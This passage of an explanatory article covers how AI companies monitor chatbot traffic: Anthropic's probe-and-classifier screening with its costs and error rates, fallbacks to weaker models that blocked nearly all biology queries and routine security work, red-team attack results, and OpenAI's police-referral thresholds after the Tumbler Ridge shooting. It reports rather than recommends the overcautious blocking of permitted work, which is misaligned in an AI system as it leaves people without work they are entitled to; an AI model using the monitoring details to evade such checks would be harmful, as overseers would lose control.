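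The figures come from OpenAI's own early tests, some of them run with partners, according to The Indian Express (2026). No independent group has confirmed the figures, and they don't include the detection rate. If the existing tool misses half of all abusive images, a classifier that finds the same number also misses half. The two tools might catch partly different images, in which case using both would find more abuse but save less time than the classifier alone.

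A 48% cut in flags would let a team that is falling behind catch up. Moderators who could review only 900 of every 1,000 flags would spend 58% of their time reviewing 520, and could use the rest to clear their backlog or lower the threshold. The hit rate would also be 72%, at which rarity should no longer cause many misses. At very high hit rates, the greater danger is that people get used to saying "yes" and confirm harmless images too readily.

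Police would gain much less, because the classifier reduces their workload only if companies had been passing false alarms on to them. If reviewers already removed the false alarms before reporting, the same number of abusive images would produce about the same number of reports to NCMEC. According to UA.News, OpenAI's head of child safety policy said that law enforcement agencies had complained of a lack of resources while the company was developing the tool.

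OpenAI also announced that when ChatGPT flags an attempt to find or create abuse material, it deletes the conversation, shows a warning and suspends the user for 24 hours without waiting for a moderator. This spares the review team some work, but a false alarm locks an innocent user out for a day, so automatic suspension needs a higher hit rate than human review does.

### OpenAI's backlog of flagged conversations

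Former OpenAI staff told *The Observer*, a British newspaper, that a backlog of flagged ChatGPT conversations lasted for months. Readers can't check their account against the company's transparency page, which lists reports and government requests but no waiting times.

If the account is accurate, the seriousness of the delay depends on which conversations were waiting. According to TGRT Haber's *ChatGPT ile konuşanlar dikkat! 'Bazı' konuşmalarınızı polise bildirdiğini itiraf etti*, OpenAI said in August 2025 that it uses special channels to send conversations in which users plan to harm others to a small team of reviewers. The length of the wait alone does not show whether the team reached the most dangerous cases within hours while minor violations waited for months, or whether threats of violence were in the same backlog as everything else.

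A company of this size could easily produce more flags than people can read. *AI Psychosis* (Pulitzer Center, 2026), a republication of an earlier *Observer* investigation, cites OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Spending five minutes on each of those users would take about 46,700 hours a week, or full-time work for nearly 1,200 people. OpenAI has not said that it sends all of these users' cases to human reviewers, and it warned that the estimate could change significantly. Members of its council on well-being told the newspaper that they didn't know how the company had calculated the estimate.

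## How do AI companies screen every conversation with few false alarms?

To block dangerous help before a user receives it, a company needs software that judges each exchange (a user's message and the model's reply) while the model is still writing, because a human moderator would be too slow. The software also has to use little compute, since it runs on all traffic. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published detailed figures for one such system, Constitutional Classifiers, which blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written list of rules that allow a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas. Claude uses the rules to write many example conversations, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them.

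### The first version

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that refused too many harmless questions and needed too much computing power. An improved version ran one classifier on users' messages and another on the model's answers. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computing power needed and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. The increase in refusals was measured on a random sample of 5,000 conversations, where it amounts to about 19 extra refusals, and it was not statistically significant. If the increase held for 100 million exchanges, it would mean 380,000 extra refusals.

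### The version of January 2026

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a replacement that checks all traffic cheaply and spends more only on suspicious exchanges.

The first check uses *activations*, the long lists of numbers that each layer of Claude already computes for every word or part of a word it writes. A *linear probe* multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results to score how harmful the exchange looks. Anthropic sets the weights by training the probe on labelled examples. A running average over recent words prevents a single odd word from triggering a flag. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for one openly available model, such a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per word or word part, while a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

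If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, a specially trained copy of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. It reads the message and the answer together, because an answer that looks innocent alone may not look innocent next to the question. Escalation does not lead to a refusal unless the combined score is also high enough:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

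Both scores are logarithms of odds, so zero means a 50% chance of harm. Suppose the probe gives an exchange a score of 2 (an 88% chance) and the classifier gives it −4 (a 2% chance). The final score is the weighted sum, 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, or about a 33% chance. A strong score from either one can therefore outweigh a weaker score of the opposite sign from the other.

Anthropic tested the system in a *shadow deployment* on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The system scored exchanges without affecting the answers users received. The last column scales the results to 100 million exchanges.

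| | Share of exchanges | Per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Checked by the probe | 100% | 100,000,000 |
| Escalated to the second classifier | about 5.5% | 5,500,000 |
| Refused | 0.05% | 50,000 |

Only about one in 110 escalated exchanges would have ended in a refusal. In adversarial tests, the first version cut the success rate of automatically generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the new version and found one serious weakness, but no single method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions.

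Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop in refusals. The paper also contains a less flattering comparison, based on Anthropic's own later implementation of the first design:

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Refusals per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for messages and answers | 100 | 73,000 |
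| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 38,000 |
| Small classifier first, larger one second | 27.8 | 36,000 |
| Probe first, combined score second | 3.5 | 50,000 |

The final design refused about 32% less often than the one in the first row, but two of the intermediate designs refused even less. These rates come from different periods and partly from different Claude models, and they depend on where Anthropic set each threshold, so small differences mean little. The final design's clearest advantage is that it uses less compute.

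### Where the saving comes from

The cost of screening an exchange in two stages is, on average,

cost of the first check + share escalated × cost of the second check

If running the second check on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the first classifier in the earlier two-stage design took about 0.33 units. It escalated about 10% of traffic to the second check, which added 0.10 units, for a total of about 0.43. The probe takes almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic, for a total of about 0.055 units. This matches the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

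Anthropic also reports that the final system uses 40 times less computation than the single classifier that read everything. Screening in stages accounts for only part of this reduction, because a newer model and more efficient software had already cut the second classifier's computation to about a third. The single classifier also used the most computation of any design in the table, and the reduction is about 29-fold when measured against the first design. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

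### How errors multiply across two stages

Suppose a system refuses an exchange only if two checks both flag it, and that the checks make unrelated mistakes. Then

combined false positive rate = first false positive rate × second false positive rate

combined detection rate = first detection rate × second detection rate

If the first check flags 5% of harmless exchanges and the second flags 1% of the harmless exchanges it receives, the system refuses 1% of 5%, or 0.05%, of harmless exchanges. Detection rates multiply too, so if each check catches 90% of the harmful exchanges it receives, together they catch 81%.

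When the two checks make related mistakes, the second factor in each formula has to be the second check's rate among the exchanges that the first check flagged. For example, both checks might flag the same innocent chemistry homework. In the extreme case, the first check flags every harmless exchange that the second would flag. The table compares the possibilities for 100 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. All figures are invented.

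| | Harmful exchanges refused | Harmless exchanges refused | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 90 | 5,000,000 | 1 in 56,000 |
| Second check alone | 90 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
| Both, unrelated mistakes | 81 | 50,000 | 1 in 620 |
| Both, same mistakes | 90 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 11,000 |

If the two checks make unrelated mistakes, the second removes 99% of the first's false alarms but adds nine misses. The pair does no better than the second check alone if both make the same mistakes, and the first check then only saves computing time. Real systems fall between these two cases. For example, if the second check flagged 5% of the harmless exchanges it received, the system would refuse 250,000 of them.

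Shared mistakes have one advantage when both checks must flag an exchange. The system misses every harmful exchange that either check misses, so it misses the fewest when both miss the same ones. Ideally, the two checks would make the same calls on harmful exchanges but mistakenly flag different harmless ones.

Anthropic's system does not fit the simple formulas exactly, because the probe's score counts again in the final decision. If an innocent exchange gets a high score from the probe, it needs a very low score from the classifier to avoid a refusal. This means the two stages are related by design, even if the probe and the classifier make different errors.

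Cunningham and colleagues tested whether the probe and the classifier make similar errors. They ranked exchanges from adversarial testing by each detector's score and found that the probe's ranking matched the classifier's less closely than two ordinary classifiers' rankings matched each other. This helps explain why combining the probe and the classifier catches more attacks. But these exchanges were attempts to obtain harmful answers, so the result does not show whether the two detectors wrongly flag the same harmless users. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did, and a classifier trained on the same rules could share some of that weakness. To settle this, Anthropic would have to publish false positive rates on ordinary science questions for each detector alone and for the two combined.

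The second stage also cannot correct the first stage's misses, because the larger classifier only runs on exchanges whose probe score reaches the threshold. It therefore makes sense to set the first threshold low and accept millions of unnecessary escalations.

### A refusal rate is not a hit rate

The 0.05% is the share of all exchanges that the system refused, whether rightly or wrongly. Anthropic has not published the hit rate, and almost any share of the 50,000 refusals could be correct. The next table assumes that the system detects 90% of harmful exchanges.

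| Harmful exchanges per 100 million | Correct refusals | Wrong refusals | Hit rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 49,910 | 0.18% | 0.050% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 49,100 | 1.8% | 0.049% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 41,000 | 18% | 0.041% |
| 50,000 | 45,000 | 5,000 | 90% | 0.005% |

Anthropic describes 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", while the paper gives it as the rate on all production traffic. The two rates are nearly the same in the top rows but differ tenfold in the bottom row, even though 99.95% of traffic there is harmless. The refusal rate can be treated as a false positive rate only if harmful exchanges are rare compared with refusals, not just compared with all traffic.

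If a hit means someone who is trying to build a weapon, the hit rate is probably tiny, since such people must be very rare among Claude's users. If a hit means any exchange that breaks the written rules, the rate could be much higher, because it also includes curious teenagers and people testing the safeguards. Anthropic could estimate the second rate by having experts read a few hundred randomly chosen refusals, which is far less work than reviewing 5.5 million escalations.

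The hit rate is unpublished, and so are the base rate, the detection rate on real traffic, the thresholds and the distribution of refusals among users. If refusals were spread evenly, a rate of 0.05% would mean one every 100 days, on average, for someone with 20 exchanges a day. But if 1% of exchanges concerned biology or chemistry and all the refusals fell on them, the refusal rate for those subjects would be 5%, and a student with 20 exchanges a day about biology would average one refusal a day.

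### What a wrong flag does to the user

The table compares the cost of false alarms under four responses. It uses invented costs of $0.001 for an escalation, $0.20 for a switch to a weaker model, $1 for a refusal and $200 for a ban (the same figure as in the earlier chatbot example).

| Response | What a harmless user loses | Cost of 50,000 wrong flags |
|---|---|---|
| Silent escalation | Nothing noticeable | $50 |
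| Switch to a weaker model | Some quality | $10,000 |
| Refusal | The answer | $50,000 |
| Account ban | Access to the service | $10,000,000 |

At these prices, all 5.5 million escalations would cost $5,500, much less than 50,000 wrong refusals would. A cheaper response breaks even at a lower hit rate if it prevents as much harm. Switching to a weaker model prevents less harm than refusing if the weaker model can also help an attacker, so switching works best when only the strongest model has the dangerous ability.

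### Switching to a weaker model

Anthropic used this response, known as a *fallback*, for Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026. When classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic argued that this was a far better experience than a refusal, and reported that fallbacks occurred in under 5% of sessions.

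That figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05%, because a session can contain many exchanges. If each session has 20 exchanges and one session in 20 contains a single flag, 0.25% of exchanges are flagged, five times the weapons classifier's refusal rate. The Fable 5 classifiers also cover much more than weapons.

A fallback can make the model much less useful to the user. Anthropic found that Fable 5 with its safeguards on performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, so a security professional gets little benefit from the newer model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the rest of the conversation stays on the weaker model unless the user switches back. Switching back may trigger another fallback, because the original request is still in the conversation. The classifiers also read files and search results, so text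 the user never typed can cause a flag.

For software developers, a flag can still mean a refusal. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn that a program gets a fallback answer only if its developer has requested one in every call to the model. A developer who forgets to do so can therefore get a refusal instead of the milder fallback.

At launch, Anthropic did not charge for requests blocked before Fable 5 had written anything. By September, it was billing for them in biology and two other categories, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It chose the categories with the lowest false positive rates, but it does not give the rates.

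OpenAI also uses fallbacks. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, its classifiers send suspicious cybersecurity traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic and acknowledged that some of it would be legitimate. At first, the checks applied to whole accounts, so a mistake could also affect a user's later requests. OpenAI planned to judge individual requests in most cases instead, and let users regain access by verifying their identity.

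Companies can also act on a flag without telling the user. Anthropic did this with one Fable 5 safeguard and then apologised, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). It had reasoned that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so an invisible one can be narrower and raise fewer false alarms. But a user who does not know about a flag cannot report it as a mistake, so the company loses a source of information about its errors. Silent escalation is different because it changes the answer only if the second check also finds a problem.

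### Biologists and security workers

Anthropic knew that Fable 5's classifiers would flag many harmless requests. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of requests that the classifiers block even though they are probably harmless. A wide margin makes a harmful request less likely to get through. Anthropic made the margin larger than in any earlier launch, and in June it added a cybersecurity classifier that flagged routine coding and debugging more often.

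Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with a safety margin so wide that it blocked nearly all biology queries, so people in other fields wouldn't have to wait weeks or months for the model. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which reduced the number of biology queries sent to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork now mostly reach Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Opus 5, and Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research.

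If the new classifier still catches everything the old one correctly caught, at least 85% of the earlier fallbacks were unnecessary, and the hit rate has risen almost sevenfold. However, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September announcement of the next version, applies the 85% only to harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology. On that description, the figure does not measure the share of all biology fallbacks that were wrong.

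Some of the evidence on security work comes from users. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO, a trade magazine, that Fable 5 had passed his routine incident response and basic forensic work to Opus 4.8. Anthropic later listed incident response and log analysis among the harmless uses its classifiers are not meant to block. These fallbacks were therefore mistakes by the company's own standard, but one expert's early tests cannot show how common such mistakes were.

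The same list classes penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its systems, as a high-risk activity that Fable 5 should block. Anthropic counts a flag as a false positive only if the classifier was not meant to block that use, so a flag on an honest penetration tester's work does not count as one. Anthropic's false positive figures therefore leave out many of the legitimate users who are most affected.

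Changes to the rules also affect these figures. Anthropic says users of Claude Code, its programming tool, can expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1. Part of the reduction comes from a policy change that allows the model to look for software vulnerabilities, which does not make the classifier any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The new safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, according to Anthropic's safety report on the model.

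Users who repeatedly trigger false alarms may leave. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that the interventions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude. This also matters for safety, because people who move to a service with weaker safeguards will send any harmful requests there instead.

Both companies place fewer restrictions on verified professionals. This makes sense if harmful requests are much rarer among verified virologists than among anonymous users who ask the same questions. But people must identify themselves and wait for approval, which is harder for a student or an independent researcher than for a large laboratory.

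### When the company closes the account

In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases of potentially dangerous biological research with Claude. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that the company closed accounts even though it could not determine whether the researchers meant harm. The researchers had bypassed regional restrictions and hidden the purpose of their work, so the decision did not depend on a classifier's score alone. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that Anthropic also limited some suspicious accounts to older, weaker models. This harms innocent users less than a ban would.

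Some experts doubt that the research was dangerous. Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;* reports that the virologist Kristian Andersen told the journal *Science* many of the experiments, if not all, were basic biology. All five cases were hits if a hit means someone who evaded Anthropic's restrictions, but even a detailed investigation did not establish whether anyone was working on a weapon.

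## When should an AI company report a user to the police?

Reporting a user to the police usually requires stronger evidence than banning them, because a company can restore an account it closed by mistake but cannot take back a police report or control what officers do with it. How much stronger the evidence should be became a public dispute in 2026, after a user whom OpenAI had banned but not reported to the police carried out a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada.

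### What OpenAI knew before the shooting

In June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. OpenAI's automated system flagged the posts, and about a dozen employees debated what to do, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Some saw signs of real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police. The leaders declined, and OpenAI banned the account.

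On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five pupils and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after it learned of the attack. After the police named her, the company discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, disclosed this in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February.

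The monitor flagged the first account, people reviewed it, and OpenAI closed it the same month. A more sensitive classifier would have given staff more conversations to read without changing their decision on this one. OpenAI already had a system for catching banned users who return, but it did not detect her second account. Finding that account would have given the company another chance to call the police, but under the same rule it might only have banned her again.

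If a company bans a user without telling the police, the user may open a new account that the company can't connect to the old one. Reviewers then won't have the history that would make the new conversations look alarming, and neither will anyone outside the company.

Outsiders can't yet judge whether the June 2025 decision was reasonable, because the conversations are not public. OpenAI gave them to the RCMP but refused to show them to provincial officials, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. In a lawsuit, the province alleges that the reviewers found a credible risk and recommended a referral. O'Leary wrote that the company did not identify "credible and imminent planning". These accounts could both be true if the reviewers saw a serious risk but no sign that an attack was close.

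### The old threshold and the new one

In 2025, OpenAI referred a user to the police only if the case involved an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*. The shooting came about eight months after OpenAI banned the suspect. A strict reading of "imminent" would exclude a user who planned an attack that far ahead, however serious or credible the plan was.

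O'Leary told the minister that OpenAI had since made its criteria "more flexible", after taking advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. The company now accepts that someone may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. She wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 to the police.

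OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the full procedure. Automated tools flag an account or conversation, and trained staff read it in context. The staff send investigators a limited number of cases that show signs of serious harm, and the investigators assess the risk with structured criteria. The company notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The wording of the threshold has barely changed, so the difference must be in how much evidence the company requires to meet it.

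O'Leary said the change came "several months" before her letter. Global News asked for the exact date but did not get one, according to its article *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. The date matters because, if OpenAI relaxed its criteria before the shooting, it already had a banned account on file that met those criteria, and rechecking recent bans might have led to a referral in time. The minister later asked OpenAI to review its previously flagged cases, according to CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026).

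Once everyone knows how a case turned out, it is also easy to say that a rule would have caught it. OpenAI staff discussed about ten cases at a meeting in the summer of 2025, according to Mint's account of a later *Wall Street Journal* investigation. The company had referred a high-school student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a school shooting, but not a teenager in Texas who role-played shooting his teachers and classmates in hours-long sessions. The Texas teenager had uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself with a gun, but as far as employees know, he has not committed any violence.

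From the published descriptions, the Texas conversations sound at least as alarming as those in Tumbler Ridge. A fair test of the new criteria would give reviewers a mix of old cases like these without telling them what happened next. The test would show OpenAI how many users who never hurt anyone the reviewers would refer along with Van Rootselaar. Even if there were hundreds, the criteria might still be right.

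### From 30 referrals a year to 200 in three months

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made "over 200" law enforcement referrals between July and September (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*; Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). At that pace, the company would make at least 800 a year, 27 to 53 times the earlier rate of 15 to 30.

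User growth explains little of this. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and more than 900 million by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The looser criteria probably explain much more. OpenAI may also have become better at finding dangerous conversations, and some referrals may have come from rechecking old cases. The two figures may also count different things, because the older one counts cases and one case can lead to reports to several agencies.

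Referrals are still very rare, at about one in the quarter for every 4.5 million weekly users. But they are now more common than emergency requests from governments for user data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 of those requests in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI made about seven times as many referrals in the following three months.

Rijo points out that the October post does not name the countries or agencies that received the referrals. It also does not report how many referrals concerned threats to specific people, how many led to arrests or charges, or how many OpenAI made in earlier quarters. Estimating the hit rate would also require knowing how many referred users turned out to be harmless. The number of flags staff reviewed, and a check on a sample of the cases they declined to refer, would be needed to estimate how much the company misses.

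OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. According to Rijo, the company has not committed to publishing a set list of figures, so the report may not answer these questions. OpenAI may not know all the answers itself, because police don't have to tell a company what happened after it reported a user. OpenAI could ask police to return a short form that records whether they already knew the person, whether they found weapons or a plan, and what they did.

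Even complete feedback would leave some cases unclear. The police might visit a user, find no weapon and hear that he was only venting. Their file would look the same whether he had been harmless or the visit had persuaded him to give up a real plan.

### Two referrals that reached the courts

OpenAI wrote in October that its referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", and linked to two news reports as support. One is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. Rijo writes that the man allegedly discussed with ChatGPT, over two months, plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

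His detention must have begun around 20 June, so this referral was not one of the 200 in the third quarter. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the complaint is reasonable, because the replies could help show whether he was using ChatGPT to write a story or it had encouraged him. The referral may have saved his son's life if he was serious, but if a court clears him, an innocent man will have spent almost eight weeks in custody.

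The other report is about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. The Ukrainian news site bzh.life appears to describe the same case, drawing on court documents and reporting by the German newspaper *Bild*. In its account, a 25-year-old Goldman Sachs analyst told ChatGPT in detail how he intended to kidnap, rape and murder his former girlfriend. OpenAI's system flagged the messages, an employee reviewed them, and the company alerted the FBI, which contacted local investigators. A court sentenced him to eight years' probation, banned him from contacting her or owning a gun, and ordered him to wear an electronic tag for two years.

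The Florida case is good evidence that OpenAI's reviewers can recognise a threat that a court will also take seriously, but it does not show that he would have killed her. Because OpenAI picked both examples, they don't indicate how the other referrals turned out.

### How many harmless users for each planned attack?

An invented example shows what could lie behind the published totals. It uses 30 referrals a year for the strict threshold and 800 for the flexible one. It assumes that 100 users a year reveal something to ChatGPT about an attack they are really planning, and that staff refer 10 of them under the strict threshold and 40 under the flexible one.

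| | Strict threshold | Flexible threshold | Added by the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals a year | 30 | 800 | 770 |
| Users planning an attack | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| Harmless users | 20 | 760 | 740 |
| Harmless users per planner | 2 | 19 | about 25 |

The flexible threshold catches four times as many planners, but it refers 38 times as many harmless users. For each additional planner it catches, it refers about 25 more harmless users.

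Many planners would never attack, and the police won't stop everyone who would. Suppose one planner in ten would attack, and a referral prevents the attack in a third of those cases. Then three of the 30 additional planners would attack if not referred, and the referrals stop one of them. Preventing one attack a year therefore requires 740 reports about harmless people.

The result depends heavily on the number of planners, which nobody knows. Tech Against Terrorism, which tracks extremists' use of technology, has counted just over 30 publicly known cases in which people used AI to prepare or commit violence, with more than 70 deaths, according to Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých*. An estimate of 100 planners a year on one service could be too high, because these cases involve several companies' models, or too low, because a public list leaves out plots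 that nobody discovered or that came to nothing.

If there were only 20 planners a year and staff referred the same shares of them, the flexible threshold would refer 99 harmless users per planner. The change would prevent one attack every five years and add about 3,800 reports about harmless people over that time. Someone could support the change under the first set of assumptions and oppose it under the second without changing their view of how bad either error is.

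### What the police can add

OpenAI's investigations team wanted the company to refer far more users to the police than it was doing, according to Mint. The best argument for their view is that the police may know things the company does not. Officers had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it, *The Wall Street Journal* reports. The conversations OpenAI had and the history the police had may each have been less alarming alone than together.

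Suppose police records show a similar history for half of the planners in the example but only 5% of the harmless users. Of the 800 people referred under the flexible threshold, 58 would have such a record, and 20 of those 58 would be planning an attack. Checking records would raise the hit rate from 5% to 34% for this group before officers visit anyone. The hit rate among the other 742 people would fall to 2.7%, so the police could check those cases more gently.

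A referral can therefore be worthwhile even when the hit rate is too low to justify a visit, if the police treat it as a reason to check their files. This works less well across borders. In the Brazilian case, the information passed through the FBI and a ministry, which may not know what a local officer knows. OpenAI has promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, partly to get them information faster.

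But the police do not always act well on what they know. The man who murdered three girls in Southport in 2024 had been referred three times to Prevent, the British government's counter-extremism programme, and a public inquiry found that he "could and should have been" stopped, according to LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*. British Columbia's lawsuit asserts that one phone call could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting. That is possible, but the police already had serious concerns about the household, and nobody can yet say whether a call would have led them to do more. An RCMP investigation was still open in July 2026, and a coroner's inquest was due to follow, according to Western Standard's *BC NDP government retains counsel to pursue legal action against OpenAI*.

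### The risks of reporting more people

OpenAI's legal team argued against more referrals at the 2025 meeting, citing privacy. The company also said that a young person and their family may be distressed when the police arrive unannounced. The findings on the mental health of people stopped in the street give this concern some support but don't prove it. A visit about a suspected mass shooting could be much more frightening than a street stop, and more dangerous if officers expect the person to be armed.

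Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, told CityNews that any such system will flag innocent people. He recalled that automated checks for child abuse images had flagged parents over a picture of their child in the bath, and that people had struggled to get their names off no-fly lists. These examples suggest that the harm of a false report depends partly on how easily someone can correct it. OpenAI lets users appeal a ban, but winning an appeal does not remove a user's name from police files.

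The burden on the police is a good argument against reporting everything, but a weak one against reporting suspected attack plans. YouTube's head of UK public policy told the Southport inquiry that the police would be "inundated" if the company reported every item of hate speech it removes. Even 800 referrals a year, spread over many countries, are few compared with the roughly 700 reports of child abuse material that OpenAI sends every day. The police could handle several times as many referrals about violence, so at this volume the harm to the people reported is a better reason to limit referrals than the workload.

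Fear of being reported to the police may also stop users from confiding in ChatGPT. More than 1.2 million users discussed suicide with it each week, according to October 2025 OpenAI figures cited by the Cyberbullying Research Center. The referral rule concerns harm to others, but these users may not know that. If fear drove away 1% of them, 12,000 people a week would lose a service that directs users in crisis to helplines. Some might talk to a friend or a doctor instead, but others might not talk to anyone.

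The same fear would affect people who are planning violence. Some might drop their plans, but others would avoid mentioning them to ChatGPT or use a service that nobody monitors. The detection rate would fall as more people learned that they could be referred to the police, even if the classifier and the reviewers were as good as before. OpenAI's published figures can't show how large these effects are.

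Some of the alternatives need less evidence than a referral. Constantin reports that since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents who linked their account to their teenager's if it closes the teenager's account over violence. OpenAI is also enabling ChatGPT to end conversations in which a user seems fixated on seriously hurting someone, and it may temporarily suspend the account if this keeps happening. A mistaken suspension does little harm, but suspending an account also does little to stop a determined attacker. An alert may do more, because a parent can lock up a gun or take a child to a doctor. But alerts only work for teenagers with linked accounts, and some families will react badly.

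### Who should set the threshold?

OpenAI's strategic risks policy chief, Brian Fishman, told the Southport inquiry that experts in the legal team make the judgement calls on police referrals, according to Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry*. The legal team argued for fewer referrals in 2025, while investigators who read the conversations wanted more. Lawyers may be better at weighing privacy, but they must also consider the company's liability, which can lead them to report too many users or too few.

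David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, argued after O'Leary's letter that companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds" and called for a national minimum. A shared rule would hold companies to account and give users less reason to move to whichever service reports the least. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town in April that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the authorities. His apology does not settle where the threshold should be, since a company can regret the result of a rule that was reasonable at the time.

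As of February 2026, Canadian privacy law did not require private companies to report troubling behaviour to the police, according to Global News. The AI minister said at the time that several AI safety bills were being prepared. In September, British Columbia's attorney general was still asking the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies could be held responsible for crimes arising from their products.

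In the United States, companies must report child sexual abuse material that they find, but the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits have to rely on broader rules about negligence and defective products. British Columbia and the local school district sued OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026. They bring eight claims under California law, according to a technology analyst's reading of the complaint (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). They want OpenAI to pay for a new school, among other costs, and to make ChatGPT safer. *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'* (Tom's Hardware) counts 37 other US lawsuits over the shooting. The claims in the province's suit are unproven.

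The province argues that privacy did not prevent OpenAI from calling the police, because its privacy policy allowed it to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public. That answers the claim that OpenAI could not call the police, but the policy leaves the choice to the company, so the argument does not show that OpenAI had to call them.

Sharma notes that no court has applied a duty to warn the police to an AI company. The closest precedent in California is probably *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which the state's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Leyton-Brown's comments suggest one difference, which is that a psychiatrist forms an opinion of the patient while they talk, whereas a chatbot carries on the conversation and the company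 has to build a separate system to judge it. The comparison is much closer once employees have read the conversations and discussed whether to call the police, as they did in this case. But a therapist usually knows who is in danger, and the public reports do not mention any intended victim in the June 2025 conversations.

*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page on which the law firm Edelson seeks victims as clients, claims that OpenAI "potentially knew about the shooting before it happened". This claim goes further than the reporting it relies on, which describes scenarios of gun violence but no plan to attack the school. The difference could be decisive in court, because a duty to report a known plan is much easier to argue for than a duty to report a disturbing fantasy.

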